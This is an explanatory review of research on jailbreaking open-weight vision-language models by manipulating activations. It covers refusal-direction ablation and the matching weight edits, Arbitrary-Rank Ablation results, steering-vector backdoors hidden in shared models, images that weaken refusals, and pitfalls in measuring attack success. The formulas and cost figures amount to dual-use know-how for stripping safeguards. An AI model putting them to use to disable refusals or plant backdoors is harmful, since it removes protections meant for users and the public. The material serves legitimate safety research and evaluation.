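# Activation-manipulation jailbreaks against open-weight vision-language models

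## What is a vision-language model, and what does it mean to attack its activations?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a street sign and ask for a translation. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, called weights, whether or not the developer has also published the training code and data. Developers train most vision-language models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and a response that does so is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model, that makes the model fulfil a request its developers trained it to refuse.

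The best-known jailbreaks depend on wording, such as a role-play, a false pretext, or a strange string of characters. Activation-manipulation jailbreaks target the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the request and the answer. Anyone who has the weights can read these numbers and work out what would change them. The easiest way to see where activations arise is to look at a request that no model would refuse.

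### From the picture to the first word

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image, such as what colour the mug is in a photograph of a kitchen table. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) describes the standard design, which consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The language model, or decoder, processes the image and text together and writes the answer.

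The encoder cuts the photograph into square patches. InternVL3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes in detail, uses pictures of 448 by 448 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. For each patch, the encoder computes a vector, which in this model is a list of 1,024 numbers. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) explains that information flows between the patches in both directions during this step. The vector for a piece of the handle therefore also contains information about the mug it belongs to.

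The connector, usually a small neural network, converts the encoder's vectors into ones the decoder can use, which in InternVL3.5-4B contain 2,560 numbers each. It may also reduce the number of vectors. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba, the connector compresses each two-by-two block of image vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Compression of that kind would leave 256 vectors, called image tokens, for the image of the kitchen table.

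The model splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors have the same length as the image tokens, so the model can process both in one sequence. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports from scans, describes the image tokens as "visual words". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) similarly describes how image vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the decoder's input like the vector of any other token. Unlike a text token, which must be one of the entries on the list, an image token can shift by tiny amounts as the pixels change, and this matters for attacks.

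The decoder is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one, called the token's activation at that layer. InternVL3.5-4B has 36 layers. If the photograph and the question together come to 270 tokens, the decoder computes 9,720 activations, or nearly 25 million numbers, before it produces the first word of the answer.

Within a layer, the attention step carries information from one token to another. For each token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes their content in those proportions. The image tokens usually come before the question, so every word of the question can draw on the picture. By the upper layers, the activation at the last position can carry information about the mug, its colour and the question about it.

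The model starts its answer from that last position. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model multiplies the final activation *h* by an output matrix *W* to get a score for every token on the list. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. In symbols, *p* = softmax(*Wh*). If "blue" has the highest probability, the model will probably write "blue". It then adds the new token to the row and repeats the calculation for the next one.

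Models differ in how they feed the picture to the decoder. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses ordinary image tokens but also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them directly to the activations of the first three decoder layers. In every version of the design, though, the picture and the question shape the same activations, and those activations determine whether the model begins by answering or refusing.

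### How a model learns to refuse

The decoder writes a refusal token by token, like any other text. Developers usually use two methods to train a model to refuse. They fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and they have it generate answers to harmful requests and reward refusals. Both methods adjust the weights until a harmful request produces activations that make the opening words of a refusal likely. In many models, the activations for refused and accepted requests then differ, on average, along a single direction in activation space, called the refusal direction.

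Whether a model has seen images when it learns to refuse depends on the order of its training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes the prevailing method as late fusion, in which developers use a connector to join a finished language model to a separately trained image encoder, then fine-tune the result. If the language model went through safety training before the joining, it learned to refuse from text alone. Three papers on models of this type report that this safety training holds up poorly afterward. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that visual fine-tuning can make a model forget its language model's earlier safety training. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that safety behaviour learned on text did not carry over properly to inputs with images, and *VLM-Guard* (2025) likewise describes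 text-based safety training as easy to undermine once vision is added.

These papers are at least a year and a half old, and practice has changed since. Developers can fine-tune on harmful requests that come with images, and public datasets exist for this purpose. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) concludes from this work that most modern vision-language models already include some safety tuning. Developers are also moving from late fusion to early fusion, which *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) defines as training on images and text together from the first step. Early fusion removes the stage in which a finished text model is adapted to images, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety examples include images.

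Outsiders often cannot tell how much visual safety training a model received. The Qwen3-VL report describes other parts of training in unusual detail. The developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all parts together on far more. A later stage tuned the decoder on text-only data. On safety, the post-training chapter mentions a filter that removed potentially harmful examples but describes no separate stage for teaching refusals. This is weak evidence about the model, since technical reports leave things out, but it shows why researchers use images to test whether a model refuses instead of assuming that it will.

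### Where an attacker can act

Security researchers distinguish white-box access, which includes a model's weights and activations, from black-box access, which covers only its inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the input, the activations or the weights. They call changes to activations or weights "model tampering".

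An attacker who manipulates activations changes them while the model is running. The attacker can add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations, or use directional ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. Neither method changes the prompt or the stored weights, and the effect ends when the intervention does. Only someone who runs the model, on their own or rented hardware, can do this.

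A change to the weights lasts. The person who runs a model can make one by fine-tuning it or editing the parameters. A person who distributes a model can do the same, and everyone who downloads that copy gets the change, perhaps without knowing. Che and colleagues add two less obvious cases: companies that keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune through an online interface, and private weights that leak.

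Users of a service built on a model normally control only the text and image inputs, and for a long time developers tested models mainly through those inputs. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both released with open weights, reportedly included no tampering attacks. Broader tests now exist for text models, such as *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models.

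An attacker can manipulate a model's activations by changing its input image, so attacks on the input and attacks on the activations can overlap. An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change a model's behaviour. The attacker chooses an objective, which is a quantity to increase or decrease, and with white-box access that objective can depend on the activations. The gradient of the objective gives how fast it would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the attacker uses it to adjust the pixels in small steps. This works because every step of the calculation from pixel to activation is smooth. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this is not true of text, because the split into tokens is not differentiable and an attacker cannot change a word by a slight amount.

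An attack on activations can mean changing them directly in the running model, or building an input that produces a similar change. *Activation Manipulation Attack* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) uses information from intermediate activations to shape the model's input. Someone who runs the model gains little from attacking it through an image, because they can change the activations or weights directly. Image attacks matter more when a service runs the model. Making the image requires white-box access, but a user could make it on a downloaded copy of the same model and then submit it to the service as an ordinary file. The image may fail there if the service has fine-tuned its copy, resizes images or filters requests. Success on a model other than the one used to make the attack is called transfer.

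Some evidence suggests that weaknesses at the different points are related. Che and colleagues tested text models from which they had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and found that attacks on activations tended to succeed on the same models as attacks through the prompt. If this holds more widely, a developer could use tampering to estimate how well a model will resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. However, this is a correlation, and removing knowledge differs from training a model to refuse.

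### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the answer as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, or another language model. The rate depends as much on the requests, the judge and the number of tries as on the attack itself.

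Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had fulfilled between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the usage policy the set was based on, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

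Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both sides. Let α be the true success rate. The rate a study can expect to report is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The figures fit a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other.

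Real judges disagree by far more than that. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight text models. One translation-based attack succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model assessed the answers. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

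Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. If each try has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of 90 independent tries succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. The phrase check counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them.

Language models can misjudge whether a jailbreak succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,642 human-checked labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as successful jailbreaks, which excluded the easy refusals that make up most answers in a typical test. The result is therefore useful mainly for deciding how far to trust a judge that reports a success, and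 is only weak evidence of how well judges recognize plain refusals.

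## What does a refusal look like inside the model?

The first word of a model's answer often shows whether it will refuse, and that word depends on the activation at the end of the request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in activation space largely controlled whether 13 open-weight chat models refused. Those models take only text, but researchers have since applied the method to vision-language models.

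### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activations near the end of the prompt. They averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other. If μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one, the difference is

*r* = μ − ν.

They did this at many points in the model and kept the difference, *r*, that worked best on a separate set of requests. The length of *r* is the distance between the two averages. Dividing *r* by its length gives the refusal direction, *r̂*, a vector of length one. For any activation *x*, the projection *r̂* · *x* is a number that measures how far *x* lies along that direction.

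Suppose an imaginary model has only two numbers per activation, and its activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (2, 0), by its length, 2, gives the refusal direction, (1, 0). The averages differ only in the first number. The second might encode something unrelated, such as the language of the request. If a new harmful request produces the activation (2.8, 0.5), its projection onto the refusal direction is 2.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.8, close to the harmful average of 3.

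Directional ablation subtracts this component from the activation:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*.

In the example, (2.8, 0.5) − 2.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.5), so the first number becomes zero and the second doesn't change. In a decoder with 2,560 numbers per activation, ablation removes one dimension and leaves the other 2,559, which helps explain how a model can stop refusing and still write normally.

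The opposite intervention adds *r* to an activation. A harmless request at (1.2, 0.7) moves to (3.2, 0.7), in among the harmful ones.

Ablation in the example sets the first number to 0, although harmless requests average 1, so the result matches neither group. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, lists this offset among the method's known weaknesses and cites a variant that accounts for it. ("Abliteration" is the usual name among practitioners for removing refusals without further training.)

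### Removing the direction, and adding it

Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and vocabulary, so *r* could reflect only those differences, and the model might not use it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations along *r* changes the model's behaviour. They tested models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

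The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused less often and gave answers that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. The researchers then tested the models on 100 harmless requests with *r* added, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

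The classifier guarded against counting failed jailbreaks as successes, which a check for refusal phrases can do. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one modified Llama 3 model offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success on six of the models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The result for Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. With the default system prompt, removal succeeded on 22.6% of requests for the 7B model and 4.4% for the 70B model. Without it, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference for the three Qwen models, whose rates stayed between 74.8% and 84.3% with or without it. Direct requests to the unmodified models succeeded at most 9.5% of the time. A person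 who runs the model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures for Llama 2 better describe the risk from that person.

Other abilities changed little. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy on it dropped consistently across models, from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where an unmodified model might well hedge or decline.

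These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects refusals, because both interventions changed behaviour as predicted in every family. They are weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and acknowledge that it might encode "harm" or "danger" instead.

### Writing the removal into the weights

A person who holds the weights can get the same effect as run-time ablation by editing them once.

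This works because each part of a decoder layer adds its output to a running activation. The output is a weight matrix *W* multiplied by some input *t*, so the activation changes from *x* to *x* + *Wt*. Suppose *x* has no component along the refusal direction, because all earlier outputs have already lost theirs. Ablating the sum then comes down to ablating *Wt*, and the edit

*W*′ = *W* − *r̂* *r̂*ᵀ*W*

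does that in advance for every possible input. In the two-dimensional example, a layer that would have added (0.6, 0.2) now adds (0, 0.2). If every matrix that writes to the running activation gets the same treatment, no activation ever acquires a component along *r̂*. Arditi and colleagues prove that the edited model behaves exactly like the original under run-time ablation.

The equivalence does not hold in some newer designs. Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.1 rescale each number in an output separately before adding the output to the running activation. If the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), an output of (4, −3) has no component along it. If rescaling doubles the second number, the output becomes (4, −6), whose projection onto the refusal direction is −2.4. Rescaling can therefore restore part of the direction that the edit removed, and Young treats simple weight edits on these models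 as incomplete.

The edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars. The result is an ordinary model file that can be shared, and Young notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts many such files. Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can switch off its refusals, though the refusals can still restrain people who use the model through someone else's service.

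Arditi and colleagues argue that their method does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals. That seems right about what is possible, but a cheaper and simpler method lets more people do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

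People can also run an altered model without knowing it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small word changes in a shared dataset can produce a steering vector that still does its advertised job, such as putting answers in lower case, but also suppresses refusals. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) showed that a distributor can hide a steering vector in a vision-language model's architecture, where it stays inactive until a chosen word appears in the prompt.

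### Does removal still work on newer models?

The models in the original experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed their safety training. A newer technique, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, adjusts weight matrices without using a refusal direction, so that their outputs for harmful requests move towards their outputs for harmless ones. Its developer reported that removing a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones.

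Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from one family. Each model received three or four direction-based edits and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, all with the same search budget and the same limit on how far its first-word probabilities could drift from the original's. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. The table gives the refusal percentages, older release first, for the unedited models, for models with the difference in averages removed, and for models edited with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation.

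| Pair | Unedited | Difference in averages removed | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

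Whether refusals became harder to remove in the newer models varied by model pair and editing method. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Both unedited models refused about the same share of requests, but the direction-based edits left on average 37 percentage points more refusals in the newer one, while Arbitrary-Rank Ablation worked about equally well on both. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more requests than its predecessor before editing, but about as few afterward. In the larger Qwen pair, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation had the largest drop in effectiveness from the older model to the newer one.

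Removing the difference in averages failed on Gemma 4, which refused slightly more afterwards. Averaged over all direction-based edits, whether Gemma 4 kept more refusals than the older Gemma depended on the requests. It kept somewhat more overall, but that increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the 772 requests from public test sets, it kept 6.8 points fewer.

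Most of these differences are uncertain. Young ran each edit only once on the four larger pairs. On the small pair, repeating the search with a different random seed changed the remaining refusals by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14-point gap between the two releases under Arbitrary-Rank Ablation also disappeared. Young modelled this run-to-run variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase for direction-based edits was larger than the variation in both. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on edited models.

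The figures probably understate what a determined person could achieve, because Young limited both the search and how far the edited models could drift from the originals. An already published edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, while Young's best version refused 14.0%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. Both published copies had drifted further than Young's versions, but their average scores on ability tests stayed within about one point of the originals' scores. Refusal removal still works on 2026 models, including one that resisted the simplest version of it.

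Four of the five newer models also accept images, but Young tested them only on text. Briglia and colleagues report that a direction estimated from text carries over imperfectly to inputs with images.

### One direction or several?

Removing one direction can stop most refusals, but the model may compute more about refusing than that direction contains. Most of the dispute since 2024 concerns what else it computes.

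*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two objections to the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful.

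Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests that lack necessary information, and requests that treat the model as a person with a body. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs came close to 0. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

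Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones at about the same pace. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

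This agreement may come partly from how strongly the researchers added each direction. At the strengths used for the main results, Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones whichever direction they added, so the refusal rates could not differ much. Adding the directions more weakly gave a similar pattern, although those from non-safety categories took effect more gradually.

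Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing one built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1% of refusals into answers on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama 3 and 81.1% on Gemma 2. Directions from single categories usually had much less effect. On Gemma 2, none of them turned more than 14.1% of refusals into answers, and the one from core safety requests turned only 1.8%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals fall sharply, while 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories remained. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure, though different test requests may explain the difference.

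Simple geometry suggests why refusal directions that share only part of their content can all be good at causing refusals when added, but poor at preventing each other's refusals when removed. If one direction is (1, 0) and another is (0.5, 0.87), their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding four units of the second moves an activation two units along the first, which is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in the earlier example. A strong enough push along either direction will therefore cause refusals that depend on the first. But removing the second direction from an activation at (2, 0) leaves (1.5, −0.87), which keeps three-quarters of the component along the first.

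To find what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. A few features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few and were often tied to a style of refusal or a subject. Steering with about ten refusal features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. These results support the view that the directions share a component and that each adds more specialised features. The study tested three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the feature analysis covered only two of them because suitable autoencoders exist for few models.

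Two kinds of refusal can also look alike inside a model only because their prompts share a template. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested for this by comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four matched prompts in six models. At every layer, the two refusals' activations were less similar than those for the matched control prompts. A shared template would make both pairs more similar, so it cannot explain what the refusals have in common.

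Other recent results support a single refusal direction more directly. Young cites work that found safety refusals could be steered along one dimension, and a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction controlled refusal while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it. Young also cites contrary evidence from Petrov, who found that the difference in averages no longer gave a working refusal direction when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones. If that result holds up, the standard method depends partly on the harmful and harmless requests being about different subjects.

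One well-chosen direction is often enough to switch most safety refusals on or off. The strong version of the 2024 claim therefore holds for controlling these refusals, but it is too simple to describe everything a model encodes about refusing.

### How training shapes the direction

Refusal is varied, yet it concentrates in one activation direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces this to the way refusals begin. In many safety datasets they open with the same few words, and training on that repetition pushes the activations in a shared direction.

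Each row of the output matrix *W* belongs to one token. When the model trains on a refusal, the loss on the refusal's first token pushes the final activation *h* in the direction

*w*ᵣ − *w̄*,

where *w*ᵣ is the row for that token and *w̄* is the average of all rows, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns. If every refusal in the dataset begins with "I", *w*ᵣ is the same each time. Requests about fraud, weapons and harassment all receive much the same push, unless differences in *w̄* cancel it out.

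Labunets measures concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 first tokens. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the activations for refused requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, even though each measurement covered 60 requests.

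Training changes weights and so affects activations only indirectly, so Labunets calculated how a small training step would change the activations. Steps towards refusals moved them along the refusal direction, and steps towards other answers moved them the opposite way. The changes lined up with this direction most clearly in the middle of the model.

Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the difference in averages. The experiment used one small model, and the attack removed only a single direction. An attacker could try removing several, and Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

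The same paper tested the model at successive stages of training. The base version, before any instruction training, refused little, and removing the direction had almost no effect. A working refusal direction was present after the first round of fine-tuning, and removing it was even more effective in later versions. This may not hold for other models. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found substantial refusal in base models, which would mean that safety training strengthens refusal that is already there.

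The safety-training method was also the strongest single predictor of how much removal reduced refusals in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a cybersecurity study of 24 open models. Refusal rates fell by a median of about 30 percentage points in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They fell by 5 to 8 points in models trained with group relative policy optimisation, which scores several of the model's own answers against each other. However, all the models in that second group were versions of Qwen3, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of other features those models share. Size may also matter, since refusal rates fell by about 48 points in a Gemma model with one billion parameters and 13 points in one with 27 billion and the same type of safety training.

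The Mistral results show why withstanding one attack is not enough to call a model resistant. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* found that removal lowered refusals in Mistral Small and Mistral Large by less than one point each. When Young tuned the edits separately for each model, refusals in Mistral Small 3.2 fell from 73.6% to 28.5% with the difference in averages removed, and to 4.2% with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. The two studies used different requests and possibly different releases, but the large gap suggests that the earlier edit was poorly suited to these models. Some developers now train models to keep refusing under ablation, and claims that those models are resistant should also be tested against an attack tuned to them.

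## Why can an image weaken a refusal?

Even a blank image can make a vision-language model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open-weight model, on HADES, a set of 750 openly harmful requests in five categories. Attaching a blank image to the requests raised the jailbreak rate by 28.13%. The paper does not give the rates with and without the image, but elsewhere it describes a fall from 77.3% to 12.2% as a reduction of 65.1%, so the 28.13% is probably also a difference in percentage points. If so, a model that fulfilled 40% of the requests as plain text would fulfil about 68% with a blank image attached, compared with about 51% if the figure were a relative increase.

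Forgetting during visual fine-tuning cannot explain the blank-image result, because the weights were the same with and without the image. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also cites two studies that found little loss of safety in the decoder after visual fine-tuning. The cause must therefore lie in how the model processes the image. Safety training on text may not cover the values that only image tokens can take. Ding and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that replacing the image tokens with text tokens made unsafe answers much rarer.

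Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the activations when an image weakens a refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that the image makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, so the model doesn't refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Here, "recognise" means only that a researcher can read the harm from the activations, or that the answer mentions it.

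### Measuring what the image changes

To measure the image's effect, a researcher runs the model on the same request with and without the image and records the activation at the last position before the answer. If *h* is the activation with the image and *h*₀ the one without it, the image-induced shift is

Δ = *h* − *h*₀.

This vector contains everything the image changed, including what the picture shows, and most of that has nothing to do with refusing. To isolate the part that matters, Wei and colleagues took harmful requests with images and sorted them by whether the model refused or fulfilled them. They averaged the activations in each group, giving μ_ref and μ_jail, and defined the jailbreak direction as

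*d* = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Here every request is harmful, and only the outcome differs.

The projection of the shift onto the jailbreak direction is *s* = Δ · *d*. If an image shifts an activation by (3, 1) and the jailbreak direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the image has moved the activation 2.6 units towards the fulfilled requests. The rest of the shift, (1.44, −1.08), is at right angles to the jailbreak direction and could encode something else, such as the colours in the picture.

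Large shifts tend to have large projections, so Wei and colleagues divide the projection by the length of the shift. The result is the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction, which in the example is 2.6 / 3.16, or about 0.82. Real values are much lower and tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests with images. Even in a successful jailbreak, most of the shift may therefore have little to do with refusal.

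Removing the image can make the comparison unfair. If a request asks how to make "this product" and only the picture shows that the product is a bomb, the text alone is harmless. The shift then reflects both the added harmful content and the use of an image to convey it. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each image with a written caption, so that both versions of a request had roughly the same meaning.

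### The case that the model misses the harm

Zou and colleagues built sets of safe and unsafe requests with related images, then made copies with captions in place of the images. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a linear probe to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time on captioned requests. Probes trained and tested on requests with images were right only about 65% of the time, which the researchers describe as barely above guessing.

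Zou and colleagues also applied the probes trained on captioned requests to requests with images. Accuracy fell to about 60%, mainly because the probes labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. They labelled about 95% of the safe requests correctly. Most harmful requests with images therefore looked harmless by the standards of text, an effect Zou and colleagues call safety perception distortion.

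They then compared the image-induced shift with the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. This difference has the opposite sign to the one in the refusal experiments, so a shift along it moves a request towards the harmless side. The more closely the image-induced shift aligned with this difference, the higher the attack success rate. However, the comparison covered only four groups of requests, and the researchers had formed two of them by splitting requests according to whether the jailbreak worked, so those two had success rates of 100% and 0% by construction.

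A probe trained on text can also score well without detecting harm. Without images, these models refuse many harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the probe may instead detect the coming refusal. When it labels a harmful request with an image as safe, it may have detected only that the model is about to answer. Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts the same result.

The 65% figure is harder to dismiss because Zou and colleagues trained those probes on requests with images. The probes could have used any sign of harm that a linear classifier can detect, yet they found little. The model might still represent the harm in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, but the result fits the view that the model had not inferred what the user wanted.

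Wei and colleagues object to the requests used in this kind of test. A request to hack into someone's device, for example, becomes a request to "perform this activity" next to a picture about hacking. Adding the image therefore also changes the wording, and the milder wording could be what makes the model less likely to refuse. Some harms, such as fraud or a breach of privacy, are also harder for a model to identify in a picture than a bomb is. If the model answers because it cannot tell what is being requested, the test has measured comprehension rather than safety.

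The comparison with captions addresses part of this objection. The image and caption versions of each request had the same rewritten text, so that text cannot account for the difference between 90% and 65%. But a caption written with knowledge of the request can state what the picture only suggests, and the image version may have been harder to understand.

### The case that it recognises the harm and answers anyway

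To avoid both problems, Wei and colleagues used requests whose text was openly harmful. They paired each one with a generated picture, an image of harmful keywords, or a combination of the two. The 7,290 harmful inputs came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, another standard test set. They compared these with 3,000 ordinary inputs from LLaVA's training data, and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

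The first step was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The first direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones. The second separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it fulfilled. The fulfilled harmful requests therefore remained separate from the harmless ones, although the model answered both.

The separation also held in the full activations. Fulfilled harmful requests clustered closely around their average, and refused and harmless requests were farther from it. Linear probes sorted the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.

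The third piece of evidence is that a substantial share of the answers from successful jailbreaks included a safety warning, even when only the picture showed the harm. If an answer explains how to do something and also warns that it is illegal, the model has in some sense detected the problem.

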